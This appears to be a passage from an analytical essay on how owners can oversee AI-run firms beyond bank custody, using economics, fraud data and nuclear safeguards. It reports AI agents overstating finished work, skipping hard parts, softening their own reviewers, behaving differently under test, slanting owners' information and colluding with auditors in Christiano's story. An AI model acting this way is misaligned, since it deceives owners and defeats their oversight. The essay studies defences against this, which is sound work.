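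A decline in quality can improve the bank balance for a while. Suppose a cleaning company has 100 customers on yearly contracts at $500 a month. In January its AI manager cuts each visit from two hours to ninety minutes, which saves $8,000 a month in wages. By the end of December the account holds $96,000 more than it otherwise would. If 30 customers then decline to renew, the company loses $15,000 of revenue a month. The bank's record shows the decline about a year late, and the owners may have credited the manager with the higher balance in the meantime.

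Poor work is harder to notice when whoever did it also reports on it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes long experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on large, hard-to-check tasks. The models often skipped the awkward parts, claimed to have finished and played down the problems. A second AI that reviewed the work caught some of this, but its verdict could be a poor guide to progress, because the runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite accomplishing less.

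This is one researcher's experience at the limit of what those models could do, and newer models have replaced them. In the post, the researcher gave about a 70% chance that this exact behaviour would shrink greatly within a year, but expected something similar to persist on tasks where even human experts disagree about what good work looks like.

### Growing dependence on the AI managers

Owners can have the legal right to dismiss a manager and still be unable to afford it. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, give the example of a secretary who keeps the files in an order that nobody else could work out. This makes the secretary very costly to replace, but the employer's bank has no record of it because the secretary spent none of the employer's money.

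An AI agent could do the same to a firm's stock system in a weekend, even if it has no wish to stay in charge, because it may simply build what works best for an agent. Meanwhile, the people who knew the old system leave. If three of them earned $6,000 a month each, the bank's record will correctly show a saving of $18,000 a month, but not that running the firm without the agent would now take four months and several new employees, which the owners might not discover until they try.

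### Influence over what the owners know

The owners of an AI-run firm decide what to ask about based largely on what the agent tells them. A custodian can correct a false balance, but it can't tell them that the agent left a complaint out of the monthly summary or chose a flattering year for comparison.

Redwood Research writes that when an AI launched its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes led to a gentler review than the user would have wanted. It also writes that an AI that had quietly skipped part of a task typically admitted it at once when the user asked whether it had completed all its instructions. However, the AI's own report gave the user little reason to ask.

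This kind of influence can also turn unapproved spending into approved spending. Suppose the café agent in the earlier example first sends its owners a market study that exaggerates the demand for bread. The owners vote for a bakery, the agent orders the ovens, and even a custodian that checks each payment against a list of approved projects finds nothing wrong.

### Approved spending that protects the managers

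Shleifer and Vishny are mainly concerned with human managers who spend this way with their boards' approval. They argue that managers invest too much in businesses they can run better than anyone who might replace them. Their example is a railway with spare cash. The owners might be better off with a dividend, but a chief executive who knows railways will prefer to upgrade the line, because that knowledge is worth more in a larger railway.

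In their model, an investment I produces profits of

a × B(I)

where a is the manager's skill and B grows more slowly as I gets larger. To put numbers on it, let B(I) be 20 × √I in millions of dollars, and let the present manager have a skill of 1 and the best available replacement a skill of 0.8.

| Investment | Profits under the present manager | Profits under the replacement | Owners' gain after paying for the investment | Loss from changing managers |
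|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $160 million | $100 million | $40 million |
| $144 million | $240 million | $192 million | $96 million | $48 million |

The owners do best if the manager invests $100 million. Investing $144 million instead costs them $4 million of value but makes the manager $8 million more expensive to dismiss, which gives the manager leverage in the next negotiation over pay or freedom of action. This works only if the money is hard to recover. A specialized plant that would sell for scrap protects the manager well, while hiring more workers gives little protection because a successor can dismiss them.

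The bank would see authorized payments to real construction companies for a project in the approved budget. Other protective spending can look even more routine. A $60,000 law firm bill might cover a change to the company's rules so that only a third of its directors face election each year, which makes it slower for owners to take back control.

In the model, only the manager's own shareholding limits the overspending, because a manager who owns part of the firm bears part of the loss. An AI manager would normally own no shares. But the model also assumes that the manager gains from being hard to replace, and it doesn't show that AI agents behave as if they do. An agent might still recommend the larger railway because it has confused the size of the business with its success.

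The table sets these kinds of drift beside the ones that custody can catch.

| Drift | What the custodian's record would contain | Does custody catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented assets | No such account, or a smaller balance | Yes, if the owners ask the bank directly |
| Transfers to unapproved payees | The payee's name | Yes, if someone checks the names |
| Spending far above plan | Larger withdrawals | Yes |
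| Overstated results | Too little money from customers | Usually, after some months |
| Purchases that never happened | No payment and no delivery | Usually, once the bill is due |
| Undeclared accounts | Perhaps the transfer that filled them | Only if the money came from a known account |
| Hidden debts and side agreements | Perhaps a loan arriving or interest leaving | Seldom |
| Income earned by cheating | An ordinary deposit | Seldom |
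| Diverted equipment | The equipment, in its usual place | No |
| Copied data or model weights | The original, unchanged | No |
| Falling quality | Lower costs, then fewer customers | Only late |
| Growing dependence | Lower wages, or nothing | No |
| Influence over the owners' information | Nothing | No |
| Approved spending that protects the managers | An authorized payment to a real supplier | No |

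### Effort moves to what nobody checks

A check can change what people do, but the table treats each kind of drift as fixed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods but of lower quality, or wear out the machines. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill test material instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils the test answers in 1989.

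A simple version of their model has two tasks. A worker spends t₁ hours on the first and t₂ on the second, and receives

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + β

where β is a fixed wage and the two α's are the rewards for an hour's measured work on each task. If the worker finds an hour equally tiring on either task, moving one from the second to the first costs nothing and earns α₁ − α₂. An employer who can't measure the second task can't reward it, so α₂ is zero. Any positive α₁ then draws hours away from the second task, and a larger α₁ doesn't help. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and reward neither task, even when the first is easy to measure.

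An owner who judges an agent by its bank balance rewards the first task. AI agents receive no wages, but training rewards some behaviours over others. Redwood Research suspects that the overselling it observed comes from poor grading of work that is hard to check. An agent may also respond to its instructions alone, as the models in Vending-Bench did when told that only the closing balance would count.

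The best evidence on how far such shifts go in practice comes from an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). Randomly chosen villages learned in advance that government auditors were certain to inspect their project, while the others faced the usual 4% chance. Afterwards Olken's engineers dug samples out of each road, estimated what it had cost, and compared that with what the village said it had spent. Guaranteed audits cut the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*.

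The auditors read the accounts and inspected the road, but they did not ask who had worked on it. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were about 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30%. Olken interprets this as officials replacing theft with nepotism, but calls the evidence suggestive. Officials who expected an audit might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

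The audits did some good even if Olken's reading is right. Hiring relatives probably harmed the villages less than missing gravel did, and the relatives did work on the road. The displacement would be more worrying in an AI-run firm if the unchecked activity did more harm than the checked one, for instance if an agent that could no longer overspend its budget began to deceive customers instead.

A check can also change the behaviour of the people watching. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data on villages where residents had been invited to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. The invitations reduced missing spending considerably, but only where no audit was planned. Owners who receive a custodian's clean report every month may likewise stop visiting the shop.

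### Christiano's factories

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a fictional account by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), describes where this might lead if AI systems ran much of the economy. In the story, AI systems design factories, run them and decide which ones to finance. People soon can't judge the designs, so they judge by results. The products sell, and people's account balances go up.

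The first failures are frauds. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything seems fine.

People fix these problems fairly easily. They stop rewarding an adviser for the number on today's statement and impose a large penalty if the money later turns out to be missing. They audit the auditors and replace one camera with a hundred. The AI systems learn to avoid anything a later inspection would expose.

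But the factories now mostly make parts for other factories, in places where few people live, and other machines build the cameras and keep the records. When someone reports a danger, ordinary AI auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be suspicious always find one but can never explain it in terms that people understand. Investigators can take a factory apart and trace a machine through the supply chain, but they can't tell what the machine is for. To find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons, they have to ask another AI. In the end, the system for detecting trouble fails, no report shows the failure, and people are dead or powerless.

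Custody would help greatly with the early part of this story. A client with an independent custodian would have had a good chance of spotting the Ponzi scheme, and a bank could have reported that the factory's revenue never arrived. Custody would not help with the later part, in which the factories exist, the investors own them and the robots are all there. An honest custodian could count every machine in a factory without discovering that it made weapons instead of the widgets its owners believed it was making.

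Christiano's story has a harder alignment problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expects, and he places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He centres it on about three years of rapid change and thinks it would be much less frightening over a longer period, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also leaves out the help that AI systems might give with alignment. He doubts that society would be so competent, and suggests that fraud and theft by AI systems might be everywhere much earlier, in which case ordinary custody would matter more than it does in the story.

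One can also reply that every failure people understood led to a better check, so perhaps they could continue in the same way. Christiano answers that a better check starts with somebody who sees what could go wrong, and that people do this slowly while the automated world speeds up. The disagreement is therefore largely about pace, and about whether AI systems can honestly explain their work to people who could not have done it. Today's AI-run firms are a long way from the point where the reply fails, since anyone can walk into Andon Market and see what it is for.

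### What a clean report does to the odds

A rough calculation shows how much a clean report should reassure an owner. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI-run firm has drifted seriously. Of the possible drift, 30% is of a kind that custody can see, and a custodian's report, properly compared with the books, catches 90% of that. The comparison also raises a false alarm in 2% of all other firms, for example because of a late payment that nobody can explain. For 10,000 such firms, the results would be:

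| | Firms | Alarm | Clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible drift | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Invisible drift | 1,400 | 28 | 1,372 |
| No drift | 8,000 | 160 | 7,840 |
| Total | 10,000 | 728 | 9,272 |

The last column applies to an owner with a clean report. The chance of visible drift has fallen from 6% to about 0.6%. The chance of invisible drift has risen slightly, from 14% to about 14.8%, because the report has removed other firms from the pool but hardly any with invisible drift. Overall, the chance that the firm has drifted has fallen from 20% to about 15.4%.

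An alarm is far more informative than a clean report. Of the 728 firms that set one off, 568 (78%) have drifted. An owner should therefore take a discrepancy very seriously and draw only limited reassurance from a clean report.

A better custodian would barely change this. If the comparison caught all the visible drift and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would still leave a 14.9% chance of drift. A long run of clean reports can't do better than that either, since each one tests for the same 30%. The result depends mainly on how much of the drift custody can see:

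| Share of drift visible to custody | Chance of drift after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 10.3% |
| 90% | 4.6% |

A firm moves up this table as its agents adapt to the checks. If they learn that owners check only the bank, and the visible share of drift falls from 30% to 10% while total drift stays the same, the number of clean reports rises from 9,272 to 9,624. Each clean report would then be weaker evidence that the firm has not drifted.

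The calculation counts firms without considering how much money is lost. Visible drift includes emptied accounts and invented assets, which can ruin a firm in a week, so the fall from 20% to 15.4% may greatly understate the benefit of removing most of it.

### What fraud investigators find

Nobody has measured what share of drift in AI-run firms custody would reveal. The nearest large body of evidence concerns people who defraud their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects cases its members have investigated, and its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories.

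| Type of fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse of the employer's assets | 90% | $100,000 |
| Corruption, such as bribes and kickbacks | 45% | $150,000 |
| False financial statements | 6% | $1,000,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 38% of cases involved more than one type. One case in three combined theft with corruption.

The first row does not show that custody would see about 90% of drift, or that a clean report would cut the chance of drift to below 5%. Those figures assume that custody can see everything in the row. The ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment, so its data exclude a manager who lets quality slide or makes the firm dependent on one system. They also exclude fraud that nobody discovered. Much of the theft that was recorded went through ordinary payments. Billing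 schemes, in which an employee gets the firm to pay a false or inflated invoice, appeared in 21% of cases, and the bank's record of such a payment is correct.

The figures on financial statement fraud support custody more strongly. It is the rarest type of fraud and by far the most expensive, and it typically goes unnoticed for two years. Some cases, like Parmalat's, involve invented cash, which one direct inquiry to a bank can expose.

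The ACFE also asked how each fraud was first detected. Tips uncovered 43% of cases, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and account reconciliation 5%. Banks and other financial institutions provided 3% of the tips, which is a little over 1% of all cases.

This doesn't prove that reconciliation is weak, because the data don't include the thefts it prevents. An employee who knows that someone compares the books with the bank every month will probably steal in some other way. The frauds that reconciliation uncovered had typically lasted 8 months, compared with 12 for those uncovered by a tip. But in 7% of cases, employees had forced or altered a reconciliation to hide the fraud.

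The source of the tips matters most for AI-run firms. Employees gave 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers together gave almost a third. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, the baristas noticed the eggs that nobody could cook. An online business run by a single agent has no employees to notice such problems, and its customers and suppliers see only their own dealings with it.

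## What has to be added to custody to close the gaps?

The owners of such a business have to arrange for someone to notice what the bank can't see. Other people, such as lenders, suppliers and whoever unloads deliveries, know much of this, and each gap needs a different one of them to close it.

### Pledges

Owners can start by asking the bank about more than the balance. A useful letter would ask:

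- Has the company borrowed from you, or guaranteed anyone else's debt to you?
- Have you signed a control agreement over any of its accounts?
- Has anyone told you that they have a claim on those accounts?
- Does the company have other accounts with you?

The last question would also reveal an undeclared account at the same bank. When the company opens its account, owners should have it give the bank permission to answer such letters, in a form that managers can't withdraw. The letter then costs little more than the bank's fee. It still won't reveal pledges of stock or invoices, or deposits at banks that nobody has written to.

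Owners can also try to prevent pledges with a clause that requires their signature, but how well this works depends on who has agreed to the clause. Suppose a company promises its first lender never to pledge its vans to anyone else, then pledges them to a second. Under New York's commercial code (*Alienability of Debtor's Rights*, New York State Senate), the promise does not stop the second pledge from taking effect. The first lender can treat the pledge as a breach, but the second lender still has a claim on the vans. A promise from managers to owners would probably be no more effective against a lender that didn't know about it.

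The clause is much stronger if the bank is a party to it. Under the same code, a lender that wants a claim on a deposit to survive the company's bankruptcy usually has to be the bank itself, get the bank to sign a control agreement, or become the bank's customer for that account. If the bank promises to allow none of these without the owners' signature, lenders lose the usual ways of getting such a claim. The signature has to be one that managers can't produce. At Evergrande Property Services, the developer kept most of the company seals, so requiring a seal would not have helped, but requiring a telephone call to a named outside director might have. The restriction slows borrowing and may raise the interest rate, since the firm has less it can quickly offer a lender.

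### Calling for claims

To check for debts, owners can write to everyone they know the firm deals with and ask what it owes them. This is easier if an AI agent runs the firm and there is a complete log of its messages, because owners can use the log to find people to ask. The log will not include a lender who dealt with the agent through some other channel.

In a company reorganization, a US bankruptcy court draws out unknown creditors by setting a deadline for claims, called the bar date. The company writes to the creditors it knows about and advertises the deadline to reach the rest. A creditor whose debt the company has not already acknowledged must file a claim by then, or it will generally get no vote and no share of the money. If Firm C went through this process, the secret lenders behind its $14 million of unrecorded debt would have to file claims or probably lose their money.

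The method has two weaknesses. A lender with a valid pledge can often keep its security without filing anything. More seriously, a company that is still trading can't set a binding deadline for claims. Delaware lets a dissolved company give its creditors at least 60 days to come forward or lose their claims, but dissolving a company is a drastic way to find out what it owes. The owners of a company that is still trading can advertise for claims, but a lender who ignores the advertisement loses nothing, and suppliers who read it may conclude that the company is closing and ask for cash.

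### Making unregistered claims worthless

A public register can help close these gaps while a company is still in business. In the United Kingdom, a lender that takes a charge (a pledge of a company's property) normally has 21 days to register it at Companies House, where anyone can look it up. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 859H* (2006), an unregistered charge is void against a liquidator, an administrator and the company's other creditors.

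Lenders have a large incentive to register. Suppose a company fails with £1 million of property and £4 million of debts, including £500,000 owed to a lender with a charge over the property. If the lender has registered, it recovers the full £500,000. If it hasn't, it shares the £1 million with everyone else at 25p in the pound and gets £125,000. Forgetting to register would cost this lender £375,000, so nobody has to supervise lenders to make them do it.

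Courts apply the rule strictly. In *In the Matter of HNW Lending Limited* (Kelly, 2026), the lender had advanced £500,000 to Larne Farms, a company in Northern Ireland, on 11 July 2024. The lender's solicitors posted the registration form eleven days later. Companies House rejected it over what the solicitors called a "tick box" issue, then rejected the corrected version too, probably because it arrived after the deadline. The solicitors heard nothing and assumed there was no problem. Larne Farms went into liquidation in May 2025, and the liquidator's solicitor told the lender about the problem that August.

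The lender asked the High Court for more time to register its charge, arguing that late registration would not harm other creditors. Kelly refused. The lender would get its £500,000 back without the charge if the company had enough money for everyone, and if it didn't, reviving the charge would take money from the other creditors. Once a company is in liquidation, only exceptional circumstances such as fraud might justify an extension. The company's director had not cooperated with the liquidator, who still had no clear picture of its finances. A register is most useful in a case like this because it doesn't depend on the managers' help.

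A search can still miss some charges. A lender that took a charge on Monday may not have registered it by Friday, so an owner who wants to know the position on 31 December should search again in late January. *The Financial Collateral Arrangements (No.2) Regulations 2003* (2003) also exempt a charge over cash or securities, the assets that custodians typically hold, from registration if the lender has possession or control of them and neither side is an individual. But the bank usually knows about such a charge on a deposit. The letter to the bank can therefore reveal many of the pledges that the register leaves out, while the register covers land and machinery, which the bank has never seen.

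Neither will find an unsecured loan. Section 859H cancels only the lender's security; the company still owes the money and must repay it at once. A legislature could go further and refuse to enforce any large loan that the lender had not registered. That would hurt careless lenders as well as secretive ones. HNW Lending was hiding nothing, but it would have lost the whole debt over a registration form. A lender who trusted the borrower to repay voluntarily could also still leave the loan unregistered.

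### Limits that outsiders have never seen

Owners who prefer to forbid their agent to borrow at all may still be bound by what it signs. Suppose the owners of the three cafés write in the agent's instructions that it may not sign any loan or lease, but say on their website for suppliers that the agent "runs the business". A leasing company reads the website, negotiates with the agent by email and leases it $80,000 of refrigeration equipment. The owners may well have to honour the lease.

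Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, separates what a principal has permitted an agent to do (actual authority) from what the principal has led outsiders to believe the agent may do (apparent authority). *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes actual authority as covering explicit instructions and whatever the agent "reasonably understands" the task to require. Apparent authority protects the leasing company. If the owners' conduct gave the company good reason to think that the agent could sign, the owners are bound even if they had privately told the agent not to. The rule puts the loss on the owners because they could have prevented it by publishing the limit, while the leasing company had no way to read the agent's instructions.

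Courts have decided little about AI agents, but recent legal writing mostly expects them to reach the same result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a court is likely to treat an AI system as the instrument of whoever deploys it, and to hold the deployer to the system's acts. It cites India's contract statute, which binds a principal whose conduct led an outsider to believe the agent had authority, and a uniform US law that recognizes contracts formed by electronic agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points to a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

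An owner has less legal recourse against an AI agent than against a human one. A human agent who exceeds their authority is personally liable, so the café owners can honour the lease and sue the manager. An AI agent has no legal duties and no money of its own, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that somebody else, such as the deployer, has to bear the duty. In the café example the owners are the deployers, so making the deployer liable would not help them recover their loss.

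Blycha and colleagues note that current protocols can show that a system authorized an agent to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it the legal authority to do so. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, with rules that software evaluates when the agent acts. Arbel and colleagues would build the check into the AI-run company. Every act would have to carry a digital certificate, and an act without one would not legally count as the company's. The AI manager could issue narrower permissions to subordinate agents, for example to buy stock but not to borrow. A leasing company that didn't check the certificate could then hardly argue that it had relied on the agent's appearance of authority. Both proposals need new infrastructure, and the second also needs new law. Neither would stop an agent from making a terrible deal within its permissions.

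Until then, owners can disclose the agent's limits in every message it sends. The mail server, which the agent shouldn't control, can add a line stating that the agent may not borrow, or sign anything above $5,000, without confirmation from a named person. This costs almost nothing apart from some lost deals, and a lender who has read the line will find it much harder to claim reasonable reliance.

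### Orders, deliveries and invoices

Spending is easier to control in advance than debt, because the bank has to carry out each payment. Owners can give the bank a list of approved payees that only the owners can change. New suppliers will then wait a day or two for their first payment, and the list doesn't control what the agent buys from an approved supplier.

A budget tied to a purpose is stricter. The owners could allow $3,000 a month for replacing equipment at each café, in a separate account for each. The agent couldn't then make a single $40,000 payment for bakery ovens. But if unspent money stays in the three accounts, they will hold a total of $45,000 after five months, so the allowance should expire at the end of each month. Even then, the agent could lease the ovens for $1,000 a month and describe them as replacements, so somebody still has to check what the money bought.

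Companies commonly do this with a three-way match, in which they compare the order, a record of what arrived, and the supplier's invoice before they pay. Suppose the agent orders coffee for the cafés:

| | Order | Delivery record | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags of coffee | 600 | 540 | 600 |
| Price per bag | $12.00 | – | $12.50 |
| Total | $7,200 | – | $7,500 |

The firm should pay the agreed price for the bags that arrived, which is 540 × $12.00 = $6,480. The invoice is $1,020 too high because it charges $750 for 60 bags that never came (60 × $12.50) and an extra 50 cents for each of the others, which adds $270. Without the match, the bank would have paid $7,500 and recorded the payment correctly.

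Ordinary software can do the comparison, but getting an honest delivery record is harder. The person who counts the bags must not take instructions from the agent about the count, and preferably shouldn't know how many it ordered. A barista who has read "600 bags arriving today" may sign for 600 without opening the boxes. If a proper count takes ten minutes and the cafés get 60 deliveries a month, counting takes ten hours a month. At $25 an hour, that costs $3,000 a year, which the cafés would recover by preventing overbilling of 0.6% on annual purchases of $500,000.

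Software that checks invoices usually lets small differences through, so that nobody spends an hour on a missing dollar. A supplier that knows the limit is 2% can overcharge by 1.9% every time, which comes to $9,500 a year on $500,000 of purchases. Services are harder to check, because nobody can count the legal advice or advertising that a firm received.

A match also doesn't show whether the firm should have bought the goods. The order, delivery record and invoice for the ovens might all agree. But if the owners accept delivery records only from staff at the three cafés, ovens sent to a bakery across town will have no valid record, and the payment won't go through. The agent could still have the ovens delivered to a café and moved later, but the café staff would have seen them.

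### What nuclear inspectors added after Iraq

All these measures are meant to find things that an organization has left out of its accounts. Nuclear inspectors also had to start looking for omissions, on a much larger scale. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors check the declarations. The IAEA Bulletin (1999) compares this work to financial accounting. Inspectors audit a plant's records, count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and use seals and cameras so that nothing moves unnoticed between visits. But these methods "tacitly assumed" that the state had declared everything.

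*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how Iraq exploited that assumption. At its Tuwaitha research centre, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Inspectors visited agreed points inside them but had no routine access to the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists enriched uranium and separated plutonium in other buildings. Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. But it also made more than 100 tons of its own, which its agreement did not require it to report at that stage of processing. Iraq was also building several large plants, which it had no firm duty to declare until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

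The inspectors counted the declared material correctly, but their count did not cover the weapons programme. The IAEA found the programme only in 1991, when Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors far wider powers. Even then, the IAEA reported that year, the Iraqis moved equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them not to. Photographs of the removal helped convince the team that Iraq had been enriching uranium in secret.

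The IAEA then added tools for checking completeness, including environmental sampling. Processing nuclear material leaves microscopic particles behind, so inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, highly enriched particles contradict that declaration, whatever the plant's accounts show. In 1992, North Korea told inspectors that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but samples from its equipment indicated several campaigns.

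The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access to more places. A state that accepts it reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere if they have questions. States also report their exports of specialized nuclear equipment, so the IAEA can learn about a buyer from its supplier, much as an auditor does by writing to a company's suppliers. Such reports would have been useful in Iraq, which had imported power supplies and centrifuge parts without the IAEA's knowledge.

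These tools depend on consent, because each state chooses whether to accept the protocol. The IAEA counted 144 states with the protocol in force in June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. Inspectors have reached their strongest finding, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, for only 75 states, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). They are still evaluating another 63 that have accepted both a safeguards agreement and the protocol.

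A state can also stop cooperating. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites in 1993, and the United Nations Security Council could not make it comply. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that before the first attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The agency now can't say how much there is or where it is. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of one enrichment plant. Iran says inspections can't resume under the threat of further attack. Murphy (2026),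 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that four Western governments called this "stonewalling" at the agency's board on 19 November.

South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary after it joined the treaty in 1991. They asked about a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that was hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and Rosenthal and colleagues count the inspectors' questions among the reasons for the disclosure.

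The owners of an AI-run firm are in a better position than the IAEA, because they can make access a condition of the agent's job before it starts. They can also look for traces that an activity leaves outside the accounts, like those of ROME's mining that Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected. But a right of access is of little use if the agent controls all the passwords, so somebody else needs to hold the administrator's login to every system the firm uses.

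### Who checks the checkers

Each measure adds another possible source of error or deception. The barista may miscount, the outside director may sign without reading, and the software that matches invoices may have a bug. The owners can't afford to keep adding checkers to check the previous ones, so some doubt will remain.

Some of the added checks can come from outsiders acting in their own interest. A lender registers its charge because it wants to be repaid, and a supplier complains about an unpaid bill without being asked. Owners can also test a checker by slipping in false invoices. A checker that misses one error in five has only about an 11% chance of catching all ten planted errors (0.8¹⁰). Such tests work less well on an AI system that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it, as some models did in Vending-Bench.

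Shared weaknesses are the more serious difficulty, because an AI-run firm will be tempted to use AI checkers, which are cheap. Suppose each checker misses 20% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that *n* checkers all miss the same one is 0.2ⁿ. Now suppose they are copies of one model, and that 10% of bad payments fool every copy, perhaps because of a style of forged invoice that the model always believes. Each still misses 20% overall, but the combined results are very different:

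| Number of checkers | All miss, independent mistakes | All miss, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

When checkers share a blind spot, the third adds about one percentage point and the fifth adds almost nothing. An owner would do better to replace one copy with something that fails in other ways, such as a person who opens the boxes or a simple program that compares three numbers. A model from another developer may also help, but models trained on similar data can share blind spots, and owners have no easy way to know how many.

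Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about AI systems checking each other. They argue that a company's AI managers would audit their subordinates carefully, because a subordinate with other goals could squander resources that the managers need. They expect companies with poor internal controls to run out of money, leaving those that pursue a consistent set of goals. But by their own account, those goals would generally be the AI managers'. If the managers want a bakery and the owners want cafés, excellent internal controls will keep every subordinate agent working on the bakery. The owners therefore need their own checks, carried out by people or programs that report to them and that the managers can't appoint, instruct or replace.
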